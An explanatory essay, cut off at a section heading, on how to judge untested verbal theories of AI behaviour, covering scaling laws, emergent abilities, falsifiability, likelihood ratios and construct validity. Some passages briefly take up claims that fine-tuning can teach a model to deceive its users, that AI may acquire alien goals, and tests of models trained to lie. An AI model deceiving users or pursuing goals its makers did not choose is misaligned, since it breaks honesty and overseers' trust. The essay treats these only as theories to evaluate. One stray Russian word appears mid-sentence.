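# How to judge qualitative theories of AI behaviour that have not been tested against data

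## What a qualitative theory of AI behaviour is, and why so many go untested

A *qualitative account*, or account for short, is a theory of how AI systems behave, stated in words, with no quantities to check. Such accounts are common in writing about artificial intelligence. One example is "Past a certain size, models undergo a phase transition and gain new abilities." According to an explainer from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress have all discussed versions of this theory.

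The sentence could apply to every neural network or only to language models of one design. "Size" could mean the number of adjustable values in the model, the amount of training text or the amount of computation, and "a certain size" is not a number. The new abilities could be anything from adding three-digit numbers to breaking into a bank's servers. It is also unclear how steep a rise must be to count as a phase transition. If a company trains a model ten times larger than its last and finds no new ability, a defender of the sentence can reply that the threshold is higher. If an ability emerges slowly over a hundredfold increase in size, the defender can call that a broad transition. This fault is *vagueness*, which means that the terms or scope of an account are so loose that many different outcomes fit it.

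Researchers still write this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describe phase transitions in which "relatively small increases in scale or training time produce qualitative changes in behaviour". Scale and training time need different experiments, because testing scale means comparing separate models, while testing training time means following a single model as it learns. They also say that they use the term broadly and do not assume the change is discontinuous, so a fairly gradual change can qualify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes abilities that appear suddenly once size or computation crosses a threshold, but notes that other researchers dispute whether the change is sudden. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind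 report on what might follow human-level AI, list as a large open question whether enough gains in quantity lead to qualitative leaps. It is reasonable to leave the question open, but without a rule for recognising a leap, two people could look at the same results and answer it differently.

Some of this looseness comes from people who repeat a theory after its author has published it. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that several famous slogans began as arguments of limited scope. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of training data, scale and the harms of human-like text, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with file compression. Other people then ignored those limits and used the phrases as general theories of what language models are. Lin calls the results folk theories, and researchers hold them as readily as lay people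 do.

### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. Its input is text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random. During *training*, a program runs the function on enormous amounts of text, compares the output with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to give that token a higher probability. Developers choose the learning procedure but don't enter grammar or facts by hand, and they find out what the model can do after training it.

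*Loss* is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is usually calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

This long first stage, *pre-training*, produces a model that continues text. Developers then *fine-tune* it on sample instructions with good answers, and on signals derived from people's preferences between outputs. Fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and harmless is often called alignment training. Lin stresses that this training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter.

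*Scale* is the size of a training run, in computation, parameters or data. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a test score, to scale. Researchers train a series of smaller models, plot the losses and fit a curve, typically a power law such as

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

where C is computation, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and a and α are numbers that come from the data. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor. If α were 0.05, the cut would be about 11 per cent each time. Genewein and colleagues judge that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, and they also cite cases in which simple ones break down.

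### Why a smooth loss does not mean smooth abilities

People care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and researchers usually measure ability with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Loss and benchmark scores can change quite differently. In CSET's example, loss fell smoothly as models grew, while scores on three-digit addition stayed poor up to a certain scale and then jumped. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from the resulting practical problem that a developer cannot use existing scaling laws to work out what task performance a fixed budget for computation will buy.

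Averaging is part of the explanation. Addition problems are a tiny part of internet text, so a model could learn to add abruptly while its total loss barely changed. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a network learns many separate skills, each perhaps suddenly, and the combined loss still declines smoothly because some skills matter far more often in the data than others.

Scoring rules also affect how progress looks on a benchmark. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) analyses a task of r steps that counts as a success only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability q, given that it got the earlier ones right, it completes the whole task with probability q^r. With ten steps, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at q = 0.5, in 11 per cent of them at 0.8, in 35 per cent at 0.9 and in 90 per cent at 0.99. Steady progress on single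 steps therefore appears on the benchmark as a long stretch of almost no success followed by a steep climb. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps this arithmetic explains.

The score also depends on how the tester prompts the model. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its results in mathematics without further training, and that a test can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A claim that a model cannot do something often means only that nobody has yet found a prompt that works.

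### Fitted curves, formal models and forecasts

A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements of loss. It predicts the loss of the next larger model, and anyone can work out how far off the prediction was. It doesn't explain why the loss falls as it does.

A *formal model* derives consequences from stated assumptions. The q^r calculation is a small example, because the steep climb follows from its assumptions by arithmetic. A formal model can be exact without being testable. Genewein and colleagues summarise the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, giving simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. Mathematicians can prove that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under that weighting. But computers can only approximate AIXI, so the proof on its own provides no figure to compare with the behaviour of a real system.

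A *forecast* names an outcome and a date, so anyone can check it when the date comes. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, extrapolates that there will be around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Forecasters' errors are also public, which is useful. CSET describes competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley in which researchers, asked in 2021, badly underestimated how language models would perform on certain tasks in 2022. The forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much closer. A good forecast doesn't need a theory, since extending a trend line is sometimes enough.

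A qualitative account is useful because it gives an idea of what is going on, which a trend line does not. But people can hold one for years without seeing a result that might have proved it wrong.

### Four conditions an account can be in

An account may be untestable as stated, testable but untested, tested and supported, or tested and failed.

The sentence about phase transitions is untestable as worded, though the idea behind it may be testable. Data could contradict a version that specified the models, the ability, the range of sizes and the minimum steepness of the rise.

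A theory is testable but untested when some result could contradict it but nobody has seriously looked for that result. Barez and colleagues discuss one example, the hope many researchers have that changes inside a network will give warning of a new ability before it shows in behaviour. In nearly all the demonstrations so far, researchers started with the finished mechanism, worked out what to look for, and then searched backwards through saved copies of the model for the mechanism's beginnings. A proper test would be to predict an ability from internal signals before seeing it, and Barez and colleagues call such work underdeveloped for the abilities that matter to safety.

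Experiments on small networks have refuted one qualitative theory and supported another. Some networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums with wrap-around, as on a clock face) soon get every training example right, stay near chance on new examples for a long time, and then improve sharply. This is called *grokking*. When researchers took such networks apart, they found that the mechanism for the general solution had grown gradually throughout the period of near-chance performance, which refuted the theory that a sudden jump in behaviour must reflect an equally sudden change inside the network. A rival theory describes a competition between a mechanism that memorises the examples and a more efficient one that computes the answer. From this theory, researchers predicted that some networks would lose the general solution again and that others would acquire it only in part, and they then observed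 both effects. These results support the theory, but Barez and colleagues caution that studies have not shown the quantitative findings to carry over to the training of large language models.

An untested account is easy to confuse with an untestable one. A testable account needs an experiment, but an untestable one needs rewriting before anyone spends money on it. Seven questions about an account's terms, scope and evidence help readers tell the two apart.

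### Why the tests do not get done

The most obvious reason is cost. To test a claim about size, a researcher wants several models that differ in little but size, including some beyond the supposed threshold. Very few organisations can pay for that at the largest scales. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass an estimated 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, appeared only in February 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, a dashboard built on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Denain and Wu note that companies also pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and whole models they never release, all before the final run.

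A jump in ability seen in one very large training run could be an accident of that run, and hardly anyone can afford to check, because repeating a run costs as much as the original. Barez and colleagues cite a study that trained models from different random starting points and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though some runs differed substantially.

The companies that can afford to train the largest models disclose less and less about them. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. For several of the most resource-intensive models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer publish the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time. Outsiders can test what such a model does, but they cannot plot the results against scale without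 those figures.

Models whose parameters anyone may download partly solve this problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* evaluated about 2,400 of them, with a focus on releases from April 2024 to March 2026. It fitted curves to earlier generations of models and checked them against later ones. This is *validation*, a check against data that could have contradicted the claim. Such tests cover only the models that developers choose to release, which may not be the ones a theory is about.

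Some accounts concern systems that nobody has built. Genewein and colleagues discuss superintelligence, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. They consider four routes to it and think researchers can fit forecasting models to historical data for only one of them, continued scaling. They find no precedent for AI that improves its own successors. Researchers can experiment on present systems instead, but the results bear on future systems only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and people often dispute whether they are.

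Models also change faster than studies of them are published. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the records that named a model, the average time from the release of the newest one to publication rose from about four months to eighteen.

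Randomised trials had used markedly older models than other kinds of study. Trials take a long time, but a good part of the delay seems to come from the choice of model, which researchers could change. Of the randomised trials, 62 per cent had picked a model family that its developer had already discontinued. Trials that named a family still in development were as current as other studies of such models, although only 22 trials fell into that group.

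In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked beyond medicine to law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Where they could, they placed the tested models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, and the gap grew by about four points a year. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that state their test date and use a model with a score on the index. The larger figure may be inflated because some test dates were estimated, or people who report dates may also pick newer models.

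About half of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader checking whether a theory of AI has passed a test may therefore be reading about a cheap model from two years ago. A newer model might have failed in the same way, as Gringras and Salahshoor note, but nobody will know until someone reruns the test.

### Five accounts

These difficulties affect five influential accounts of AI to different degrees. The emergent-abilities account is that skills absent in small models appear suddenly in larger ones. Describing such changes as phase transitions adds an idea from physics, that a system's collective state changes abruptly at a critical value of some condition. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and alignment training teaches it little more than a style of answering. The hot mess theory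 is that smarter systems act less coherently, so a very capable AI would fail more by acting erratically than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The fifth account is that AI trained by present methods will acquire alien goals, which its makers neither chose nor would endorse. Critics of this last account ask whether any observation could count against it.

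## Seven questions that expose vagueness, circularity and missing tests

Psychologists had trouble with theories stated in words long before language models existed. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) describes what usually happened to such theories in clinical, social and personality psychology. Researchers get excited about a new theory and apply it widely. Then they get negative results, and results that nobody can repeat. The theory's supporters make an excuse for each failure, and eventually people lose interest without anyone having shown the theory to be false. One of Meehl's examples is "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. A reviewer who read 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that researchers still didn't know how real groups compare with individuals.

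Meehl (1990) returned to this pattern and described its "proliferation of ad hoc hypotheses". An ad hoc hypothesis is one that someone adds to a theory only to save it from a particular bad result. For example, after a larger model shows no new ability, a defender of the theory might reply that the threshold for a phase transition must be higher. That may be right, but until somebody tests it separately, the failure is the only reason to believe it. A theory that is patched this way after every failure can last indefinitely.

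Most of the seven questions below come from Meehl, from the philosophers he drew on, or from psychologists who later took up his complaint. A bad answer to one of them shows what someone would have to fix or measure before anyone could find out whether the account is true. An account with a bad answer may still be true, and regulators sometimes have to act before anyone knows.

### 1. Which systems and conditions does the account cover?

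"Language models cannot plan" could be about a model that has to answer immediately, a model that writes pages of reasoning first, or a model that can run programs it has written. A theory without a stated scope is hard to refute, because its supporters can respond to each counterexample by saying the theory was never meant to cover that case.

Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, connects this problem with the assumption behind every experiment that other things are equal. Experimenters can control only the disturbing factors they know about, so a supporter of the theory can always blame a failed prediction on one nobody has thought of. He proposes that a theory specify which factors can influence the result and which cannot. If a factor not specified as relevant turns out to matter, that counts against the theory, because it was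 at least incomplete. He also discusses the psychologist Eiko Fried's proposal that authors write a "falsification paragraph" stating the conditions under which their hypothesis should and should not hold.

For an account of AI, the list would include the model's design and size, its stage of training, the prompt, the tools it has and how much computation it may use on each answer. Few accounts are that detailed, but even two or three entries help. Someone who writes "language models cannot plan, however long they are allowed to work on the answer" can't later dismiss a model that plans successfully by saying it was given more time.

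A narrow scope is acceptable. "Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, answering without tools, get most five-digit multiplications wrong" is a modest claim that many people could check in an afternoon, though it gives little information about next year's systems. Researchers go wrong when they test a narrow claim and assert a broad one, as when a paper on a single old model ends with a conclusion about "AI".

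### 2. Can its terms be measured without already knowing the outcome?

The claim "Models fail at tasks that require real understanding" is circular if the only way to tell whether a task requires understanding is to see whether models fail at it. It then means "models fail at the tasks they fail at", which is a *tautology*, a claim made true by its own definitions. The circularity is easy to miss because "understanding" has an ordinary meaning and the sentence sounds like a discovery. It becomes visible when models pass a test that supposedly required understanding and people conclude that the test never required it.

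The solution is an *operationalisation*, a rule that turns a word into something measurable. For instance, before any model sees a set of problems, a researcher could ask teachers to sort them into those a student could answer from memory and those a student would have to work out. This is a crude stand-in for understanding, but the teachers don't know how the models will do, so the models' results could now contradict the claim.

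Meehl warns against demanding too much precision here. He thinks most psychological concepts are unavoidably *open*. Researchers can keep adding to the signs by which they recognise anxiety, for example, and each sign is only probably connected with it. The concept also gets much of its meaning from its place in a larger theory. Psychologists who dislike this looseness can invent a strict definition in a few minutes, but it usually has little theoretical interest. Meehl calls this "fake operationism". Defining intelligence as a score on one benchmark is an example, because the score is measurable but hardly anyone who argues about machine intelligence means that by the word. Meehl is equally critical of people who settle for fuzzy words.

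He also notes that when researchers drop one sign of a concept or give another more weight, they change what the concept means. The change may well be an improvement, since finding better concepts is part of the purpose of research. But if a field replaces its reasoning tests every time models master them, "models have got better at reasoning" may mean something different from one year to the next.

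So a term is usable, even if its definition is imperfect, when two people can apply the same rule for it separately, before the results are in, and mostly agree.

### 3. What does it exclude?

Karl Popper, the philosopher whose ideas Meehl adapted, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (English edition, 1959) that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A failure can refute a general theory, but no number of successes can prove it. As Meehl explains Popper's view, a theory gains credibility by surviving tests that it could easily have failed. Almost no test could refute the claim that "AI will change society in ways that nobody expects".

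Most accounts exclude something, if only weakly, and probabilities can express how much. Suppose a company is about to train a model ten times larger than its last, and its score on some benchmark could do four things: fall, stay level, rise a little or jump. A specific account puts a probability of 0.8 on a jump and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other outcomes, which gives them 0.067 each. A vague account fits all four equally well, so it puts 0.25 on each. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of what happened under one account divided by its probability under the other:

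- If the score jumps, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 to 1 in favour of the specific account.
- If anything else happens, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.067 = 3.75 to 1 in favour of the vague account.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely beforehand, and considered no others, should have a credence of about 0.76 in the specific account if the score jumped and about 0.21 if it did not. A second success in an independent test of the same kind would multiply the odds by 3.2 again, to roughly 10 to 1.

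The vague account looks better by comparison when its rival fails, even though it gave nobody any guidance. It can outlast a series of precise accounts this way, so its survival is weak evidence that it is right. A forecaster who knows nothing about the benchmark should put 0.25 on each outcome, but it is a mistake to offer those figures as an explanation.

Supporters of vague accounts seldom write down the probability they give each outcome. Whether the score jumps or stays level, they say afterwards that the account led them to expect it. In effect they claim a probability of 0.8 for whichever outcome occurs. But the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, and four at 0.8 add up to 3.2. Dividing 1 equally among the outcomes gives each 0.25 again.

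A tautology is even less informative, because adding it to an account changes none of the predictions. An example is "a model succeeds at a task once it has the capability for that task", where having the capability just means being able to succeed. With this sentence added, the specific account still gives a jump a probability of 0.8, and the vague account still gives every outcome a probability of 0.25. The likelihood ratio between an account with the tautology and the same account without it is therefore 1, whatever happens. Mathematical results also follow from their definitions and assumptions, but they can be very useful because people often fail to notice what they have assumed. Observations are then evidence about whether the assumptions fit a real system.

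Many claims about AI have the form "models can do X". Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, explain why such claims are so hard to refute. They distinguish theories that predict a particular effect from theories that predict only that effects of some general kind can occur. Their example of the второй type is the theory that bodily sensations activate related abstract ideas, so that people who have just held a hot drink might judge a stranger to be a "warmer" person. This theory implies only that some combinations of sensation and idea will produce an effect, and there are countless combinations to try. If one fails, a researcher can reasonably try another rather than reject the theory.

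They illustrate the difference with numbers, starting from a credence of 0.5 in each theory. For the weaker theory, they suppose that a given effect is real with probability 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.02 if it is false. For the stronger theory, the probabilities are 1 and 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in both cases, so if the effect proves real, credence in either theory rises to 0.83. If the effect proves not to exist, credence in the stronger theory falls to zero, while credence in the weaker one falls only to 0.48.

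The claim "Fine-tuning can teach a model to deceive its users" resembles the weaker theory. One failed attempt to produce the deception barely lowers credence in the claim. With the same numbers, ten independent failures would lower it to about 0.30, but only if people publish them.

Positive results for such theories also need more care, because experiments sometimes detect effects that aren't there. Oberauer and Lewandowsky assume that a study detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. In a hundred tests of the weaker theory, about six effects are real. The studies detect five of them and give about five false alarms, so half of the apparent discoveries are wrong. In a hundred tests of the stronger theory, the studies detect 48 real effects and give two false alarms.

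When a theory firmly implies its predictions, a small research budget is usually better spent testing a new prediction than repeating a test the theory has already passed. In their example, a successful repeat raises credence in the stronger theory from 0.80 to 0.83, while a successful new prediction raises it to 0.94. But when a "models can" finding is surprising, it is sensible to repeat the experiment before building anything on it.

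### 4. Where does it differ from a named rival?

A language model that answers "42" when asked for 17 + 25 may have learnt to add, or it may have memorised the answer because the sum appeared many times in its training text. The correct answer supports both explanations equally. They predict different results on long sums that appear nowhere in the training text, so those are the sums to test.

Oude Maatman points out that some other theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, can always account for a successful prediction. Researchers can't rule out every rival, but they can choose predictions that few rivals share. It helps to name a specific rival, because it is then at least possible to calculate how probable an observation would be if that rival were true. Nobody can do this calculation for "the account is false", because that covers every other possibility at once.

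Sometimes the rival is just common knowledge. Meehl imagines having a theory of the weather. If he predicts rain some time next April, nobody is impressed when it rains. Predicting more rain in April than in May does little better, even with excellent statistics. If he predicts seven rainy days in April and there are exactly seven, people may pay some attention, though they will probably call it luck. If he correctly names the seven dates, they become seriously interested, and if he also gets the inches of rain on each date nearly right, they will think the theory has a lot going for it. Each prediction would have been less likely than the one before to come true without the theory.

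Much of the evidence for qualitative accounts consists of correct predictions about direction alone, such as that a score will go up or that one group of models will beat another. Such a prediction will be right by luck about half the time. Statistical significance doesn't fix this because, in Meehl's view, two groups in psychology almost always differ at least slightly, so a large enough study will find a difference in one direction or the other.

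Several such predictions together are much better evidence, because the chance that five independent ones all pass by luck is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Oude Maatman makes a similar point about verbal theories, which can imply a whole pattern of increases and decreases across conditions. He considers predicting such a pattern far riskier than predicting one direction.

The figure of 1 in 32 assumes that the tests are independent and that each score was equally likely to rise or fall. Both assumptions often fail in AI. Five mathematics benchmarks given to the same models are closer to one test than to five, and scores on most benchmarks rise as models grow, whatever the reason. If each of five scores had a 90 per cent chance of rising anyway, all five would rise 59 per cent of the time, and an account that predicted this would deserve very little credit. An account's predictions of decreases are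 therefore worth looking for.

### 5. Was the prediction recorded before the data?

A theorist risks embarrassment by listing the next model's weaknesses before its release, but not by explaining them a week after it. Fitting an account to results already known is called *accommodation*, and scientists generally give it less credit than prediction. Many now *preregister* their studies, which means they publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they look at the data.

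Oberauer and Lewandowsky think it matters less than people suppose whether a prediction was made before or after seeing the data. They imagine a psychologist who believes that physical actions activate related ideas. She predicts that people who have just leapt over a gap in the floor will score higher on a religiosity questionnaire, because of the phrase "leap of faith". She preregisters the prediction, and it comes true. Another psychologist runs a memory experiment and explores the data afterwards. He hadn't expected to find that when people mix up words from a list, they tend to confuse words that were close together. He later learns that an established family of memory theories implies this pattern.

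They judge the unplanned finding to be the better evidence. The memory theories imply the pattern without further assumptions, they already had other support, and nobody designed them to explain these data. The first psychologist needed a chain of extra assumptions to get from bodily actions to religiosity, and any of them could have been wrong. Likewise in physics, astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and the oddity still counted as strong support for the theory.

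So the date is a rough substitute for something more important: whether there were good reasons for the theory that did not depend on the result. This seems logically right, but outsiders can rarely tell what a theorist was thinking when writing the theory, and in AI, theories and results often appear within weeks of each other. A recorded prediction remains the easiest evidence to check because outsiders can look up its date.

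Readers also need to know how many predictions failed. Suppose 32 research groups each guess the direction of five effects and register their guesses as predictions. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group gets all five right. If the other groups don't report their results, readers could easily mistake that group's perfect preregistered record for evidence of a good theory. Oberauer and Lewandowsky make the same objection to theories that suggest endless experiments, a few of which are bound to work.

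### 6. Does the measurement capture the concept?

If a model's score on an honesty test falls, it may have become more willing to deceive, or it may know less and make more mistakes. A measurement's *construct validity* is the degree to which it captures the concept it is named after. Oude Maatman uses the example of stress. Blood tests can measure cortisol, a hormone connected with stress. If stress is a state of the body, the level of cortisol measures it fairly directly. If stress is the experience of feeling stressed, cortisol is indirect evidence at best, and an injection of the hormone might not cause stress at all. A more accurate blood test would not help decide between these two meanings.

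The measurement is one of several assumptions that every test takes for granted. Meehl writes the logic out as

(T and A and C) → O

where T is the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions about instruments and methods, C the conditions of the experiment and O the expected observation. If O doesn't occur, it follows only that T, A or C is false. He imagines a study of whether social fear affects what people see. The psychologist picks introverted teenage boys by questionnaire and has a research assistant behave in a way meant to make them anxious. Nothing happens. Perhaps fear has no effect on vision. But the questionnaire may be a bad measure of introversion, the boys may not have been afraid, or the assistant may have forgotten her instructions.

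This is how failed tests lead to ad hoc repairs, and it is often impossible to tell an excuse from a fair objection. Every science has this problem, but Meehl thinks it is less severe in physics. Physicists' theory of how a particle accelerator works has strong evidence of its own, and it deals with much the same subject as the theories they test with the accelerator. Personality questionnaires and most AI benchmarks have no such backing.

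A theory also gains no support from passing a test that uses an invalid measurement. Oude Maatman says that if he tried to measure the brightness of stars by looking at the Christmas lights on his ceiling, astronomers should ignore the result even if it happened to be right. People scrutinise a test much more closely when the result goes against them, so a bad measurement that favours a popular theory can go unnoticed for a long time. The best protection is to check the measure separately beforehand. For example, a researcher could give an honesty test to one model trained to lie and another trained only to be ignorant, and see whether the scores distinguish them. The dispute over the hot mess theory centres on this kind of problem, with critics questioning the measure of incoherence.

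### 7. Does the conclusion survive other ways of making the words precise?

"Larger models are more honest" might be true if honesty means making fewer false statements, and false if it means giving the same answer whatever the user appears to want. Both readings are reasonable, and a researcher who tests only one may learn nothing about the other.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that a model of a natural population can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so every model distorts something. He proposed building several models of the same problem with different simplifications. If they all led to the same qualitative result, he called it *robust* and trusted that it didn't depend on the details of any one model. For example, he found that species in uncertain environments tend to evolve broad niches, which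 let them live in a wide range of conditions. He needed no exact quantities for this, which makes the method attractive for theories stated in words.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommend much the same for data analysis. They imagine a study with 50 equally defensible methods of analysis and ten researchers, each of whom preregisters one at random. All ten then run all 50 analyses on the same data and get the same mixture of results. If each gives special weight to the analysis they preregistered, they may still reach different conclusions, only because they randomly picked different analyses. It would be better to run every defensible analysis, or a broad sample if there are too many, and report how far the results agree.

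For an account of AI, this means choosing several measurable definitions of the main word and testing the account under each one. If four definitions of "honesty" that competent people would accept all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the wording. If the results differ, the account isn't necessarily false, but it has at least two meanings, and its author should say which one to judge it by.

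The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that if all the models are wrong, their agreement is not in itself evidence of truth. Models can agree because they share a mistake. For example, four honesty tests might all measure how well a system does on exams if the same people wrote them, using the same kind of question and the same model to mark the answers. Counting every conceivable definition doesn't help either, since anyone who dislikes a result can find a silly definition that reverses it. Someone has to judge which definitions are fair, preferably before seeing the results.

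### Whether a verbal theory needs a formal model

Writing the theory as equations or as a computer program seems an obvious cure for several of these problems. Many of the psychologists who complain about weak theories recommend it, including Oberauer and Lewandowsky. Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, make the case with a restaurant that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The large pizza is more food, because the area of a circle is πr², which gives 254 square inches for the large pizza and 226 for the two small ones together. Nearly everyone learnt this formula at school and would accept it as the right way to compare the pizzas, but most people count the pizzas without noticing and think that two must be more food.

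Guest and Martin think scientists make the same sort of mistake about their own theories. They recommend turning a theory in words into a *specification*, an exact description of what the theory implies, and then into an *implementation*, a program that a computer can run. Only then does the researcher derive hypotheses and collect data. If the program behaves in a way the theory doesn't allow, or the data contradict the hypothesis, the researcher has to go back and find out which earlier step was wrong, rather than invent a new hypothesis to fit. At each step, researchers have to write down things they had assumed without realising it, so a critic who disagrees with an assumption can see exactly what to change.

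Oude Maatman reads Paul Smaldino, another advocate of modelling, as going further and suggesting that psychology can advance only by adopting formal models. Oude Maatman accepts that such models are useful. Equations make it easier to work out what a theory implies, and they can yield exact predictions that few rival theories share. Simulations can also reveal consequences that nobody would find by unaided thought. But he objects that none of this establishes what the theory's words refer to. An exact prediction is of little use without an instrument that measures the right thing accurately, because people can otherwise blame a failed prediction on the instrument. To build one, researchers have to work out clearly, in words, what they want to measure. He warns that modelling can make matters worse by drawing attention away from measurement and towards the mathematics.

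He also doesn't think a theory has to be formal to make risky predictions. His example is the claim that DNA is a double helix, which was a prediction about what exists and could easily have been wrong. He adds that if the real benefit of modelling is that it makes people think carefully about their assumptions, they could just do that directly.

Guest and Martin show that people can agree on a theory in words, and even on the formula behind it, and still reason from something else. Telling them to think carefully is a poor remedy, because the people who got the pizza problem wrong probably believed they had. Writing a program exposes the mistake. But the pizza example doesn't show that modelling has improved psychology's theories. Smaldino's stronger position is hard to maintain because the double helix was a risky and successful claim that didn't depend on a formal model. Oude Maatman argues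 convincingly that a formal model is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a theory testable. He also claims that modelling distracts researchers from measurement, but offers little evidence beyond the example of one research group.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Guest and Martin allow specifications in ordinary language, and Oude Maatman mainly wants theories to be more specific. They differ mostly over what to do first, and Oude Maatman's order seems safer for accounts of AI. For example, anybody can write an equation in which the strength of a model's goals, g, grows with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The equation gives an exact value of g for every model, but nobody knows what to measure in a neural network to check that value.

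## Emergent abilities: the claim that skills appear suddenly as models grow

The emergent-abilities account began with measurements. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published test scores for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each family consists of models that one developer built in several sizes to much the same design. The researchers plotted each model's score against its training computation. On eight tasks, scores stayed near the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it.

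One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training, and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as mathematics, history and law, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. The other tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

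The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design of the network might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind, and at 540 billion parameters it beat chance. People who thought that more scale would not be enough had made a testable prediction, and PaLM's result showed that it was wrong.

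Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models, and that performance stays flat up to a critical threshold and then climbs. They called this change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems, which is a looser definition than physicists use.

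### A definition that every ability meets

The quoted part of the definition excludes almost nothing. A network with two parameters can't answer questions in Persian, so that ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The same is true of nearly everything else language models can do. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post from the following year, Wei concedes that the definition is "true in an uninteresting way" for most tasks if the smaller models are small enough. He mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that the definition should name a particular model size, but thinks few people worry about this.

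The account's substance therefore comes from the other two conditions, suddenness and unpredictability. Wei and colleagues did not say how steep a rise must be to count as sudden. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a well-known example in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The apparent leap is between two models that differ in size by a factor of 13, with no measurement between them. Wei accepts that the rise might look smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. He thinks it would still be remarkable that the small models' scores give no way to predict it, so his case depends mostly on unpredictability.

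The threshold also varies widely. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list first appeared at between 9 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a range of about 28,000 to 1. They note that the threshold for a given ability isn't fixed either. For example, on 14 tasks a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Similarly, one team found that fine-tuning on instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, and soon afterwards another team got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues were right to report this, but if the threshold can move, their account isn't contradicted when an ability appears early or late.

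### How a scoring rule can make a jump

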